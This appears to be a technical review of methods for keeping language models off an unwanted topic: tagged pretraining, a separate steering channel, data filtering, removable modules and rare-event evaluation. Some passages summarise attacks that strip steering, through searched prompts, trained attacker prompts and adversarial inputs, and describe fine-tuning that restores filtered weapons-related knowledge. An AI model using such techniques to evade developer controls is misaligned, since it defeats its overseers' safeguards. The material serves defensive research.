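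These results come from models running without their tags. Higuchi and colleagues did not test a tag with a prompt that conflicted with it. A model that infers little from a short prompt might follow its tag more reliably, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

### A description that absorbs the preference for a topic

An earlier fine-tuning experiment shows what else a model can learn to associate with a tag. Fine-tuning on medical textbooks teaches a model medicine, but it also makes the model more likely to predict medical text in any context. In *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) separated the two effects by starting each training text with the sentence "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook." They left this sentence out of the loss.

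Their argument starts from a corpus in which every text $x$ has the same property $c$, such as being about medicine. The probability of a text is then

$$p(x) = p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning can raise $p(x)$ in two ways. It can raise $p(c)$, which makes medicine more likely in general, or $p(x \mid c)$, which makes the details of a medical text easier to predict once the topic is clear. Raising $p(c)$ quickly lowers the loss because it improves the prediction of every text in the corpus at once. When a description has already given the topic, the loss covers only $p(x \mid c)$, so it does not push the model to change $p(c)$.

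Zhang and colleagues tried this on LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, with 18 textbooks containing 25.7 million tokens. They measured the model's preferences by the probability it assigned to topic words after "The text is about". Ordinary fine-tuning made medical topics more likely and other topics less likely. When the description came before each text, the probabilities hardly changed, even after several passes through the books.

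Fine-tuning with the description also changed predictions on general web text less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Zhang and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the original using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the divergence was 0.082 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.036 with the description.

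The model still learned medicine. In another test, the team fine-tuned it on 13 textbooks one after another and gave it 500 quiz questions on each subject. It answered 53.5% correctly before fine-tuning, 60.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 60.5% after fine-tuning with descriptions.

The wording of the description mattered little in the experiments on topic preferences. A random string of letters and digits protected the preferences about as well. In an example sentence, this string made medical words less likely before fine-tuning and more likely afterwards. The model had learned to treat the string as a sign of medicine, much as Gao and colleagues' models learned from random strings that replaced website names.

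This suggests that a medical tag on medical text could keep a model from bringing up medicine unprompted. It would not keep the model from continuing the topic once a prompt raises it, because the model used its new knowledge to answer quiz questions that had no description in front of them. The experiment also started from a model that already had settled expectations about topics. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the effect would persist after training on billions of tokens.

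### What a tag adds beyond the context

A model learns to use a tag only to the extent that the tag improves its predictions. Halfway through an article on antibiotics, the earlier paragraphs have already made the topic obvious. A medical tag adds almost no information there, so training does little to make the model rely on it.

Castillo and colleagues measure what a tag adds with conditional mutual information. Let $C$ be the context, $Y$ the next segment of text and $F$ the tag, or any other signal about that segment. Then

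$$I(Y;F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F)$$

Here $H(Y \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty about the next segment for someone who has read the context, and $H(Y \mid C,F)$ is the average uncertainty left once they also have the signal. Castillo and colleagues prove that a model's average loss on a segment cannot fall below $H(Y \mid C)$ if the model ignores the signal. Using the signal can lower the loss to $H(Y \mid C,F)$. The difference between the two is the most that training can reward a model for using the signal.

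A clean tag on a rare topic adds little information, because a tag cannot add more information than there is uncertainty about the tag itself. In the corpus of a million documents, about 2% have the medical tag at the middle threshold. Before the model has read any text, the uncertainty about a document's tag is therefore only about 0.14 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The tag adds even less once the context reveals the topic.

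A developer can increase the reward by making the signal more detailed or the context less informative. Castillo and colleagues did both.

### A separate channel for steering

Their model, MANCELLE-3B, has 3 billion parameters and takes as input both ordinary text and a set of features describing what the next segment should and should not contain. The team built the training data from FineWeb-Edu in four steps.

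1. **Cutting and splicing.** They cut the documents into segments of 128 tokens. At 15% of the boundaries, about 63 million in all, they shuffled the continuations, so a passage about a rash might lead into one about tax returns.
2. **Finding features.** They ran each segment on its own through Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, and used a sparse autoencoder to list its active features. The signal therefore described only that segment and not the text before it.
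3. **Building a vocabulary.** The autoencoder had 65,536 features, many of them vague or redundant. The team kept the clearer ones, grouped those with similar descriptions and selected the groups that best covered the corpus. This left 844 units, each with a description in words.
4. **Choosing the signal.** For each segment, they listed some of the most active units as positive features and some inactive ones as negative features, about a dozen of each on average.

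After a splice, the team chose negative features differently, picking those that the original continuation would have activated much more strongly than the new one did. After the passage about the rash, for example, the signal might have tax as a positive feature and skin disease as a negative one. Splicing thus gave the model millions of examples in which the signal was right and the context was misleading, which a perfect clean tag on whole documents would never provide.

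The signal also carries much more information than a two-way tag. Twelve units chosen from 844 could carry at most about 88 bits, and the real figure must be lower because related features tend to occur together.

The model's encoder turns the features into lists of numbers, which the decoder uses while it predicts the text. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so words in the prompt cannot change how the encoder represents a given set of features. Ordinary tags share a single stream with the text, so a prompt can change how the model represents a tag that comes after it. A separate encoder makes it harder for the context to override the features, but this can still happen because the decoder also reads the prompt.

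The features of the next segment are unknown while the model is still writing it, so Castillo and colleagues also trained the model to predict them from the text so far. During generation, the model feeds its predicted features into the encoder. These add no information, since they come from the context, but the decoder has learned to depend on this input. A developer can steer the text by mixing in other features or by replacing the predicted ones entirely. Those other features can come from example texts or from a one-sentence description of the concept.

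After pretraining, the team fine-tuned the model on about 1.25 million conversations. In 361,000 of them, GPT-4.1 mini had written the replies around an unrelated concept, which gave the model more practice at following a signal that the conversation did not suggest.

### How well the channel held up

Castillo and colleagues asked the model to answer ordinary questions while bringing in an unrelated concept. When they asked why Kobe beef is expensive and steered towards loans and mortgages, one answer compared the price to the balance on a corporate loan and claimed that the beef usually comes from Argentina. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency.

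The team then added text to the question to try to remove the concept from the answer while keeping the answer fluent. In one test, a program searched for effective wording. In another, a second language model learned by trial and error to write the added text. The hardest test used artificial inputs that didn't have to correspond to real words, and the attacker could use the model's internal calculations to improve them.

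The table covers 50 concepts. A concept counts as broken if the method had steered it successfully before the attack and its score then fell by at least half a point without a similar drop in fluency.

| Model and method of steering | Concept score before attack | Score kept after wording search | Concepts broken by trained attacker | Score kept after artificial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, features from examples | 1.38 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
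| MANCELLE-3B, features from a description | 1.18 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a concept in the prompt | 1.65 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, concept in the prompt | 1.22 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3 3B, concept in the prompt | 1.20 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

Pythia is the most useful comparison because the team fine-tuned it on the same steered conversations. It followed the concept more strongly than MANCELLE-3B before the attacks, but its adherence fell far more under the two harder ones. Fine-tuning on steered conversations therefore explains only part of MANCELLE-3B's robustness.

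The team also trained a smaller version with about 400 million parameters, along with ordinary models on the same documents. After the attacks, the version with the separate channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the concept when its features came from examples, while no method on the ordinary models scored above 0.93. But the ordinary models had scored lower before the attacks and kept a similar share of their scores, so at this size the experiment is clearer evidence of stronger steering than of greater resistance to attack.

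In a separate comparison at the smaller size, splicing modestly raised the strongest steering, by 12.2%, without reducing fluency. Models with and without splicing were about equally robust to the wording search, possibly because models this small followed the hostile instructions poorly anyway. It is therefore still unproven that splicing helps models resist prompts.

### Steering away, and the limits of the method

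All of these attacks tried to remove a concept that the developer had added. A developer who wants to avoid medicine has the opposite problem, because the user's text adds the concept and the steering has to keep it out. Castillo and colleagues tested steering away from a concept only when there was no attacker. They chose questions whose answers normally include the concept and measured how far each method could suppress it.

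Computing the features for the concept and reversing them worked best. MANCELLE-3B then suppressed the concept with less loss of fluency than the comparison methods. When given a negative description, the model wrote *more* about the concept, because the program that turns descriptions into features encoded the concept but not the negation. To steer the model away from medicine, a developer would therefore describe medicine and reverse the resulting features, instead of asking for "no medicine".

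MANCELLE-3B also writes less well than the models it was compared with. While steering, it scored about 0.9 out of 2 for fluency, compared with about 1.6 for Qwen2.5 with a prompt. Qwen2.5 had far more training, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the separate channel. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, MANCELLE-3B answered 35.0% of questions correctly, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the small drop in general ability to repeating the same training data nearly ten times.

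Repetition is a less convincing explanation for the smaller models, which all learned from the same documents. On a combined score where random guessing earns zero, the version with the separate channel scored 0.154. An ordinary model of similar size scored 0.221, and one with only 286 million parameters scored 0.213. The separate channel may therefore reduce general ability, at least in small models.

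The protection also depends on keeping attackers out of the model's internals. When the attack could directly change some of the vectors the model adds in its layers, MANCELLE-3B kept only 28% of its concept score. Subtracting the concept from the activations removed up to 39% of the score while the text stayed reasonably fluent. Anyone who downloads the parameters can also set the features to medicine. Even without such access, a prompt might influence the features the model predicts for itself, although Castillo and colleagues expect such an attack to require knowledge of the internals.

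Preparing the features took only 5–10% of the project's computation because the team reused the same labelled text many times. Labelling enough text to train without repeating any would take about half as much computation as pretraining. In return, the developer gets a broad vocabulary and doesn't have to choose the unwanted topic before training. However, a developer who wants to exclude medicine but keep biology needs to separate the two, and grouping features with similar descriptions could merge them.

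## Removing the topic from the training data

Tags, guidance and separate steering channels all leave medical knowledge in the model. With filtering, the developer removes medical text before training so that the model doesn't learn medicine in the first place. There is then no tag to override and, ideally, no medical knowledge for a clever prompt to draw out. However, filtering also removes some permitted text, and the developer can't switch the topic back on for a user who needs it.

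### Whole documents or single tokens

The simplest filter deletes every document that the labeller flags. Rathi and Radford compared this with two methods that act on single tokens. In token masking, the document stays in the corpus, but its medical tokens don't count towards the loss. Let $m_t$ be 0 if the token $x_t$ is medical and 1 if it is not. Training then maximises

$$\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

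The model still receives the medical tokens as input but is never trained to predict them. Token removal uses the same loss and also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original token.

On the page about the walk to the mill, masking would let the model read "doxycycline" in the text leading up to the café without training it to write the word. Removal would leave gaps in the sentence about Anna, making the text less coherent. But Rathi and Radford point out that a model may learn something about medical words just by reading them, which masking still allows.

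Removing flagged documents also discards any permitted text in them. To measure the side effects of filtering, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on filtered corpora, setting the thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When filtering by token and filtering by document worsened a model's predictions on medical text equally, filtering by token did less damage to its predictions on biology.

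Glarou and Jaggi found less of an advantage for token removal. They trained models with about a billion parameters, removing 20% of the tokens by each method, and measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with a model trained on all the data. Document removal raised the loss by 1.27 on medicine and 0.44 on biology, while token removal raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Token removal had a much larger effect, but with both methods the increase on medicine was about three times the increase on biology. They tried only one setting of each method at this size, so Rathi and Radford's comparison across many thresholds is better evidence on selectivity.

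Filtering works less well when labels are wrong, because it removes acceptable text and leaves in text on the topic. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of only 44% at a recall of 98%, so more than half of what it flags is acceptable text. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor labeller can lower the threshold to catch more of the topic, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

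### How much a filtered model still knows

*Deep Ignorance* is the largest of the published experiments described here. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised material. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document containing at least two terms from their list of about 6,000. For a third, they filtered the web text in the same way, but for the later material they used a classifier to check the flagged documents and restore some of them. They trained all three on the same number of tokens, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

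The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the team gave the model each option separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

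In this second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. When the answer options were shown, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but models treated with circuit breaking did worse still. Circuit breaking is further training that scrambles a finished model's activations when it processes text on the unwanted topic. Filtering out nearly a tenth of the documents did not noticeably reduce general knowledge in the team's tests, apart from a slight drop on one broad test under the stricter filter.

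An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples. The paper reports a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge. Raw accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%.

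The larger figure counts only the part of the score above chance:

$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

If a model answers some questions from what it learned in training and the rest at random, an accuracy of 33.7% means that it answers about 12 questions in a hundred from training, and 30.8% means about 8. The unfiltered model had so little knowledge of the subject that filtering could not remove much, so this experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a model with good knowledge of it.

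The two teams also set their filters differently, which probably explains part of the gap between their results. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, while Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which no harmless ability fell significantly.

Chen and colleagues also found that a more accurate labeller can make a worse filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, recognised harmful documents slightly better than a small fine-tuned classifier, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94. But when they used Claude to check the small classifier's choices, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on everything. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were unlike real web pages. A developer should therefore judge a filter by the model it produces as well as by the labeller's score.

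Medical knowledge is easier to measure, because small models can learn enough medicine to answer some exam questions correctly. After filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores on biology and had no effect on other subjects. Document filtering removed less medical knowledge. The document-filtered model's loss on medical text matched that of an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, while the model trained with token removal matched one trained with less than a seven-thousandth.

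### Teaching the topic back

Anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with scientific papers of the kind they had filtered out. They trained on 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. Models that had only circuit breaking quickly returned to the unfiltered model's level.

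The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a customer might when adapting a model for an unrelated purpose. This undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models learned nothing about the unwanted biology. A customer is therefore less likely to bring a topic back by accident if the developer removed it from the training data.

Other experiments give very different figures for how much fine-tuning a filtered model can withstand.

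| Experiment | Model and missing topic | What counted as recovery | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, weapons-related biology | Matching the unfiltered model on exam questions | More than 305 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters, biology | Predicting biology text as well as the unfiltered model | 85 to 92 million |
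| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters, medicine | Predicting medical papers as well as the unfiltered model | 0.1 million |

A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of one novel. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it learns the facts that an exam tests. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the fine-tuning settings that restored each model fastest. Their result shows that a filtered model can start to sound medical after very little training, but it doesn't show that the model has become good at medicine.

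Filtering by token made recovery slower in both studies that compared it with filtering by document. In the largest models Rathi and Radford tested, recovery after token removal took about nine times as much fine-tuning as recovery after document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about two.

They also combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, which made the most medical of the removed documents less probable. This model needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but did slightly worse in biology. That is still only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried a related idea, training some models on documents with deliberately false biology, but this often raised the models' test scores instead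 of lowering them.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands more. They expect that person's main obstacle to be the scarcity of good training text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. The argument is much stronger for a rare, specialised topic than for medicine, since anyone can download millions of medical papers.

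### A filtered model can still read

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't stop it from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right abstract.

A model trained on data with medicine filtered out may still be able to explain the dose of doxycycline if a user pastes the drug's leaflet into the prompt. If the model can search the web, it may find the leaflet itself. Filtering can't keep the model off medicine in these cases, because the model can continue text about a topic it wasn't trained on.

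Circuit breaking filled this gap in the experiment, as models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. However, no combination of defenses worked when the team first fine-tuned the model on the missing biology and then supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on why the developer removed the topic. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool gives limited extra help to someone seeking dangerous information, because that person could search without it. That argument doesn't help a company that wants to keep its recipe assistant from explaining antibiotics to customers. But a company that runs the model on its own servers could use the limit to its advantage by giving only trusted users access to a medical database.

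### Confining the topic to removable parts

A developer who wants one model with medical knowledge and another without it would normally have to train both. Some newer methods instead train one model on all the data and steer what it learns about the topic into parts of the model that the developer can later delete.

During training, a program calculates how to adjust each parameter so that the model predicts the current text better, and these adjustments are called the gradient. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which changes the gradient according to the text's topic so that text on the unwanted topic mainly updates a reserved part of the network.

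Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. It treats three kinds of text differently:

- For text that the labeller confidently places on the topic, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change.
- For text that is confidently off the topic, the program switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
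- For uncertain text, training runs as usual and can change everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method's main advantage is that it can still work when some medical text is unlabelled. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in medicine, an unlabelled medical page mostly changes them too, so setting them to zero removes much of what the model learned from that page. With ordinary filtering, the whole network learns from every page the filter misses.

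Shilov and colleagues first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, trying to remove the Spanish. Filtering lost much of its effect as soon as a little Spanish went unlabelled. Their method lost its effect more slowly, but it made the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

They then removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia and compared it with two models trained on filtered data. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, selective masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. But masking also slowed learning of everything else, so the model needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

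*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several topics at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted topic to every layer of the network. Text on a restricted topic always updates that topic's module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. When training on ordinary text, the program sometimes switches on a module at random so that the shared parameters work with or without it. A developer can later switch off any module, or delete it before publishing the model.

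The first test used two million synthetic children's stories with 48 topic labels. Four topics had modules, and the other 44 formed the general data. For comparison, the team trained separate models on filtered stories. Each model's score is the percentage of its training that an ordinary model took to reach the same loss, so a model that scores 100% is as good as one trained on everything. The table gives the scores on the four topics when the model was supposed to lack all four.

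| Story topic | Filtered model | GRAM with all modules off |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 64% | 61% |
| Aliens | 69% | 69% |
| Eras | 90% | 90% |
| Cultures | 84% | 85% |

Switching off the modules had almost the same effect as filtering. But neither method made the model much worse at predicting stories about eras, presumably because it had learned nearly everything it needed from the other 44 topics. Filtering can't make a model bad at a topic if the model can learn the same things from the permitted text.

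The same problem appeared with real text. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language. When only the virology module was on, the score for Lisp fell to 7%, but those for nuclear physics and cybersecurity fell only to 65% and 76%. A model can learn little Lisp from other texts, but it can probably learn a good deal that helps with cybersecurity from ordinary code and papers. Medicine shares so much with biology that it may well be more like cybersecurity than Lisp.

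The team then removed the labels from half the training data. Their filter kept all unlabelled text, and GRAM trained on it with every module switched on. The last column gives the score after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of each removed subject.

| Labels | Method | General text | Removed subjects | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Filtering | 99% | 53% | 58% |
| All | GRAM | 96% | 54% | 63% |
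| Half | Filtering | 99% | 85% | 85% |
| Half | GRAM | 96% | 60% | 76% |

With complete labels, GRAM and filtering removed about the same amount, and filtering kept slightly more general ability. GRAM removed far more when half the labels were missing. The team dropped those labels regardless of content, but a real labeller tends to miss the same kinds of page, such as those full of euphemisms. Such errors might be harder to handle, because a module that has never trained on labelled euphemisms may not absorb unlabelled ones.

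GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering is that a single training run with four modules gives 16 combinations of topics, where filtering would need 16 runs. A rival method that used the same amount of training compute did as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. It trained one filtered model, then added each topic through a removable adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained separately. But switching on several adapters at once made the model worse at everything, a problem GRAM's modules had to a lesser extent.

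Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, so the study doesn't show whether a model with its virology module off would avoid talking about viruses. They also did not test the effect of fine-tuning such a model for conversation, which could make the modules less separate from the shared part. Anthropic, which collaborated on the study, has not used the method in its production models.

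### Keep the unwanted text or remove it?

Korbak and colleagues favored tagging unwanted text over removing it from the training data. In their experiment, tagging gave a better overall balance between control and general ability than filtering did. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), states that developers should impose human preferences during pretraining but still include text that violates them.

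A model may also need to know something about bad text to avoid it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly from other properties in their activations. They wrote more toxic text at first, but methods for reducing toxicity after pretraining then worked better on them. Too much toxic text, however, seemed to make the models harder to steer again.

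Chen and colleagues argue for removing the harmful material because conditional training still teaches it to the model, so a prompt designed to get past the tag may draw it out. The attacks on Korbak's models support this concern, because the scores kept rising from round to round. Filtered models did no better in those attacks, but the attacker was looking for toxic language and personal data, which a model can produce without knowing any particular facts.

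O'Brien and colleagues think the difference between knowledge and propensities explains why the two sides have found opposite results. Knowledge, such as how to grow a virus, is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise facts, and a model can form an insult from everyday words. Consistent with this, they found that models from *Safety Pretraining* trained on filtered data did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

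The distinction is still a hypothesis. It rests on comparing experiments that used different models, data and attacks, and none of them filtered the same corpus once to remove a body of knowledge and once to remove a propensity.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model has to know a topic in order to refuse it. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with token masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the rule badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

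Their explanation is that a model filtered for medicine only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxic text, which uses familiar words in an unpleasant way. The document-filtered model may have struggled because the filter kept many pages with medical words, such as the page about the walk.

The filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wants a model to discuss headaches but refuse questions about viruses therefore has reason to keep both subjects in the training data.

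The argument for removal therefore applies mainly when the developer wants a model that doesn't know medicine. A developer who instead wants a model that doesn't continue the topic has a reason to keep the text, because the model has to detect when a prompt is leading it towards medicine. Rathi and Radford's result weakens this reason when the topic is a body of knowledge, but only if the developer removes single tokens and adds refusal training afterwards.

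Both methods can help when a model only needs to avoid raising the topic unprompted, and neither argument matters much in that case. For a children's story generator, tagging from the start of training may be the better choice, since avoiding gore depends more on judging tone than on lacking facts.

Medicine involves both knowledge, such as facts about doxycycline, and propensities, such as the habit of offering advice to anyone who mentions a rash. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which had never been trained to refuse, answered a question about bone cysts by calling them a type of bacteria.

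## Testing whether the model stays off the topic

A model that never brings up medicine unprompted may still continue the topic when it appears in a prompt, or answer medical questions correctly. A developer therefore needs a separate test for each of the three goals, and another to check that the model still does everything else well.

| Goal | Test | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Not raising medicine | Thousands of passages written without a prompt | A model trained on the same text without tags |
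| Not continuing it | Many continuations of each prompt, on and off the topic | The same untagged model, given the same prompts |
| Not knowing it | Medical questions, then fine-tuning on medical text | A model trained on unfiltered text, and guessing |
| Keeping other abilities | Biology questions and ordinary writing tasks | The untagged or unfiltered model |

### Writing without a prompt

The simplest test is to start the model with the clean tag alone and count the passages that contain medicine. Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 passages of 10 to 128 tokens from each model. If 1% of an untagged model's passages are medical, a sample that size will contain about 41, and a tagged model with none is clearly better. If the untagged rate is only 0.05%, the untagged model will produce about two on average and has a 13% chance of producing none. Finding none from the tagged model would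 then be weak evidence that the tag had worked.

The sampling settings also affect the result. Korbak and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and excluded the least likely tokens, which together had about 10% of the probability. Both settings suppress rare words, so a model that passes under them might still name a drug when it samples from its unmodified probabilities. The test should use the product's own settings and its usual length of text, because 128-token passages can't show whether medicine appears later in a long article.

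### Prompts near and far from the topic

Prompts for the continuation test should fall into three groups.

| Prompt | Example | Good continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | "The café at the mill" | More about the café |
| Adjacent | "Ticks wait on grass stems and" | More biology, without the treatment of bites |
| On the topic | "The doctor looked at the rash and" | A fluent change of subject |

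Each group needs prompts ranging from a few words to a few pages. Long medical prompts can outweigh the tag, and Higuchi's models had trouble with very short prompts when run without their detailed tags.

The kind of text in a long prompt also matters. *Don't Think of the White Bear* tested nine open models by telling them not to mention a word, adding up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measuring the probability of the forbidden word. The word became most likely after text related to the topic and least likely after repetition. The main measure used the longest passages as its baseline, so the experiment is better evidence about the kind of text than about its length. It also measured probabilities rather than finished writing. Still, the result is a reason to include several paragraphs of biology among the long prompts, not just unrelated padding.

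One answer per prompt isn't enough to measure a model's risk of failure or compare it with another model's. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They first used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so gives one fixed answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. But with 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

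Harmless rewording also changed the probability of a harmful answer, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, so a test of topic control should include several wordings of each prompt. Even a large fixed set of prompts can't measure how the model would do against someone who keeps searching for better ones, which is how Korbak's models were attacked.

The grader should score the quality of each continuation separately from its topic, as Castillo and colleagues did, because a model can avoid medicine by writing gibberish. The untagged model's results also matter, because a model too weak to follow a medical prompt could look well controlled. Similarly, in the experiments by Castillo and colleagues, some methods seemed to resist attack mainly because they had barely steered the model.

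### Questions and fine-tuning

Knowledge tests matter most for a developer who has filtered the data. A model trained with tags should know medicine, and testing it without the tag shows what anyone who downloads it can get from it.

*Leak@k* (2025) found that tests of unlearning usually use greedy decoding, which can hide knowledge the model still has. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but random sampling produced correct answers. *Leak@k* illustrates one way this can happen. Once sampling has picked the first token of a sensitive answer, the model assigns much higher probabilities to the rest.

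Both papers studied unlearning, and a model that never saw the topic may have less hidden knowledge to uncover. Asking each question several times is still an easy precaution, but it also makes lucky guesses more likely. On a question with four options, ten random guesses have a 94% chance of including the right answer. Open questions reduce this problem, and so does comparing the model's score with the score expected from guessing.

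The developer should then fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered models on the same medical text, test both at regular intervals, and report how much text the filtered model needs to catch up, as in the hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*. Measuring both exam answers and the prediction of medical text is useful, since the two may recover at different speeds. The developer should also try several fine-tuning settings, since a poor choice makes the model look more resistant than it is.

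### Checking what else has changed

A model that never mentions medicine has still failed if it also avoids every mention of ticks. Every medical test should therefore be accompanied by biology prompts and questions and by general tests of knowledge and writing.

The variety of a model's output needs a separate check, because a model that writes only cake recipes would pass the test without prompts. Korbak and colleagues measured how widely the words in 2,048 passages were spread over the vocabulary, and how often words repeated within a passage. Their comparison with GPT-3 also detected serious repetition and loss of variety, but it favoured models trained in the ordinary way. A developer testing topic control should make such comparisons only on permitted text. Otherwise, the intended loss of medical text will be counted as a loss of ability.

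### How many samples a rare topic needs

Suppose a model writes $n$ independent passages and none mentions medicine. If the true rate of medical passages is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact version.

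| Passages with no medicine | Upper bound on the rate | Medical passages this allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.07% | 730 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a test the size of the one Korbak's team used found no medical passages, that result would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 730 per million. This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. Finding one medical passage would raise the limit to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of passages tested.

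*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of different ages and sexes. If a developer divides 4,096 continuations evenly among three kinds of prompt at four lengths, each of the 12 combinations gets about 341, and the bound for each rises to 0.9%.

Sampling more answers to the same prompt doesn't test how the model responds to other prompts. A developer who generates 100 continuations from each of 41 prompts has 4,100 passages but has tested only 41 prompts. Even if none of those prompts led to medicine, as many as 7% of similar prompts still could.

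If a product generates a million outputs a day and strays onto the topic at a rate of one in a million, it will fail about once a day. To show by plain sampling that the rate is no higher, a tester needs three million passages that all stay off the topic. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

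Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples. The developer samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. Write $p(y)$ for the probability of a passage $y$ under the real model, $q(y)$ for its probability under the altered one, and $h(y)$ for a grade of 1 if the passage is medical and 0 if not. The estimated rate is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

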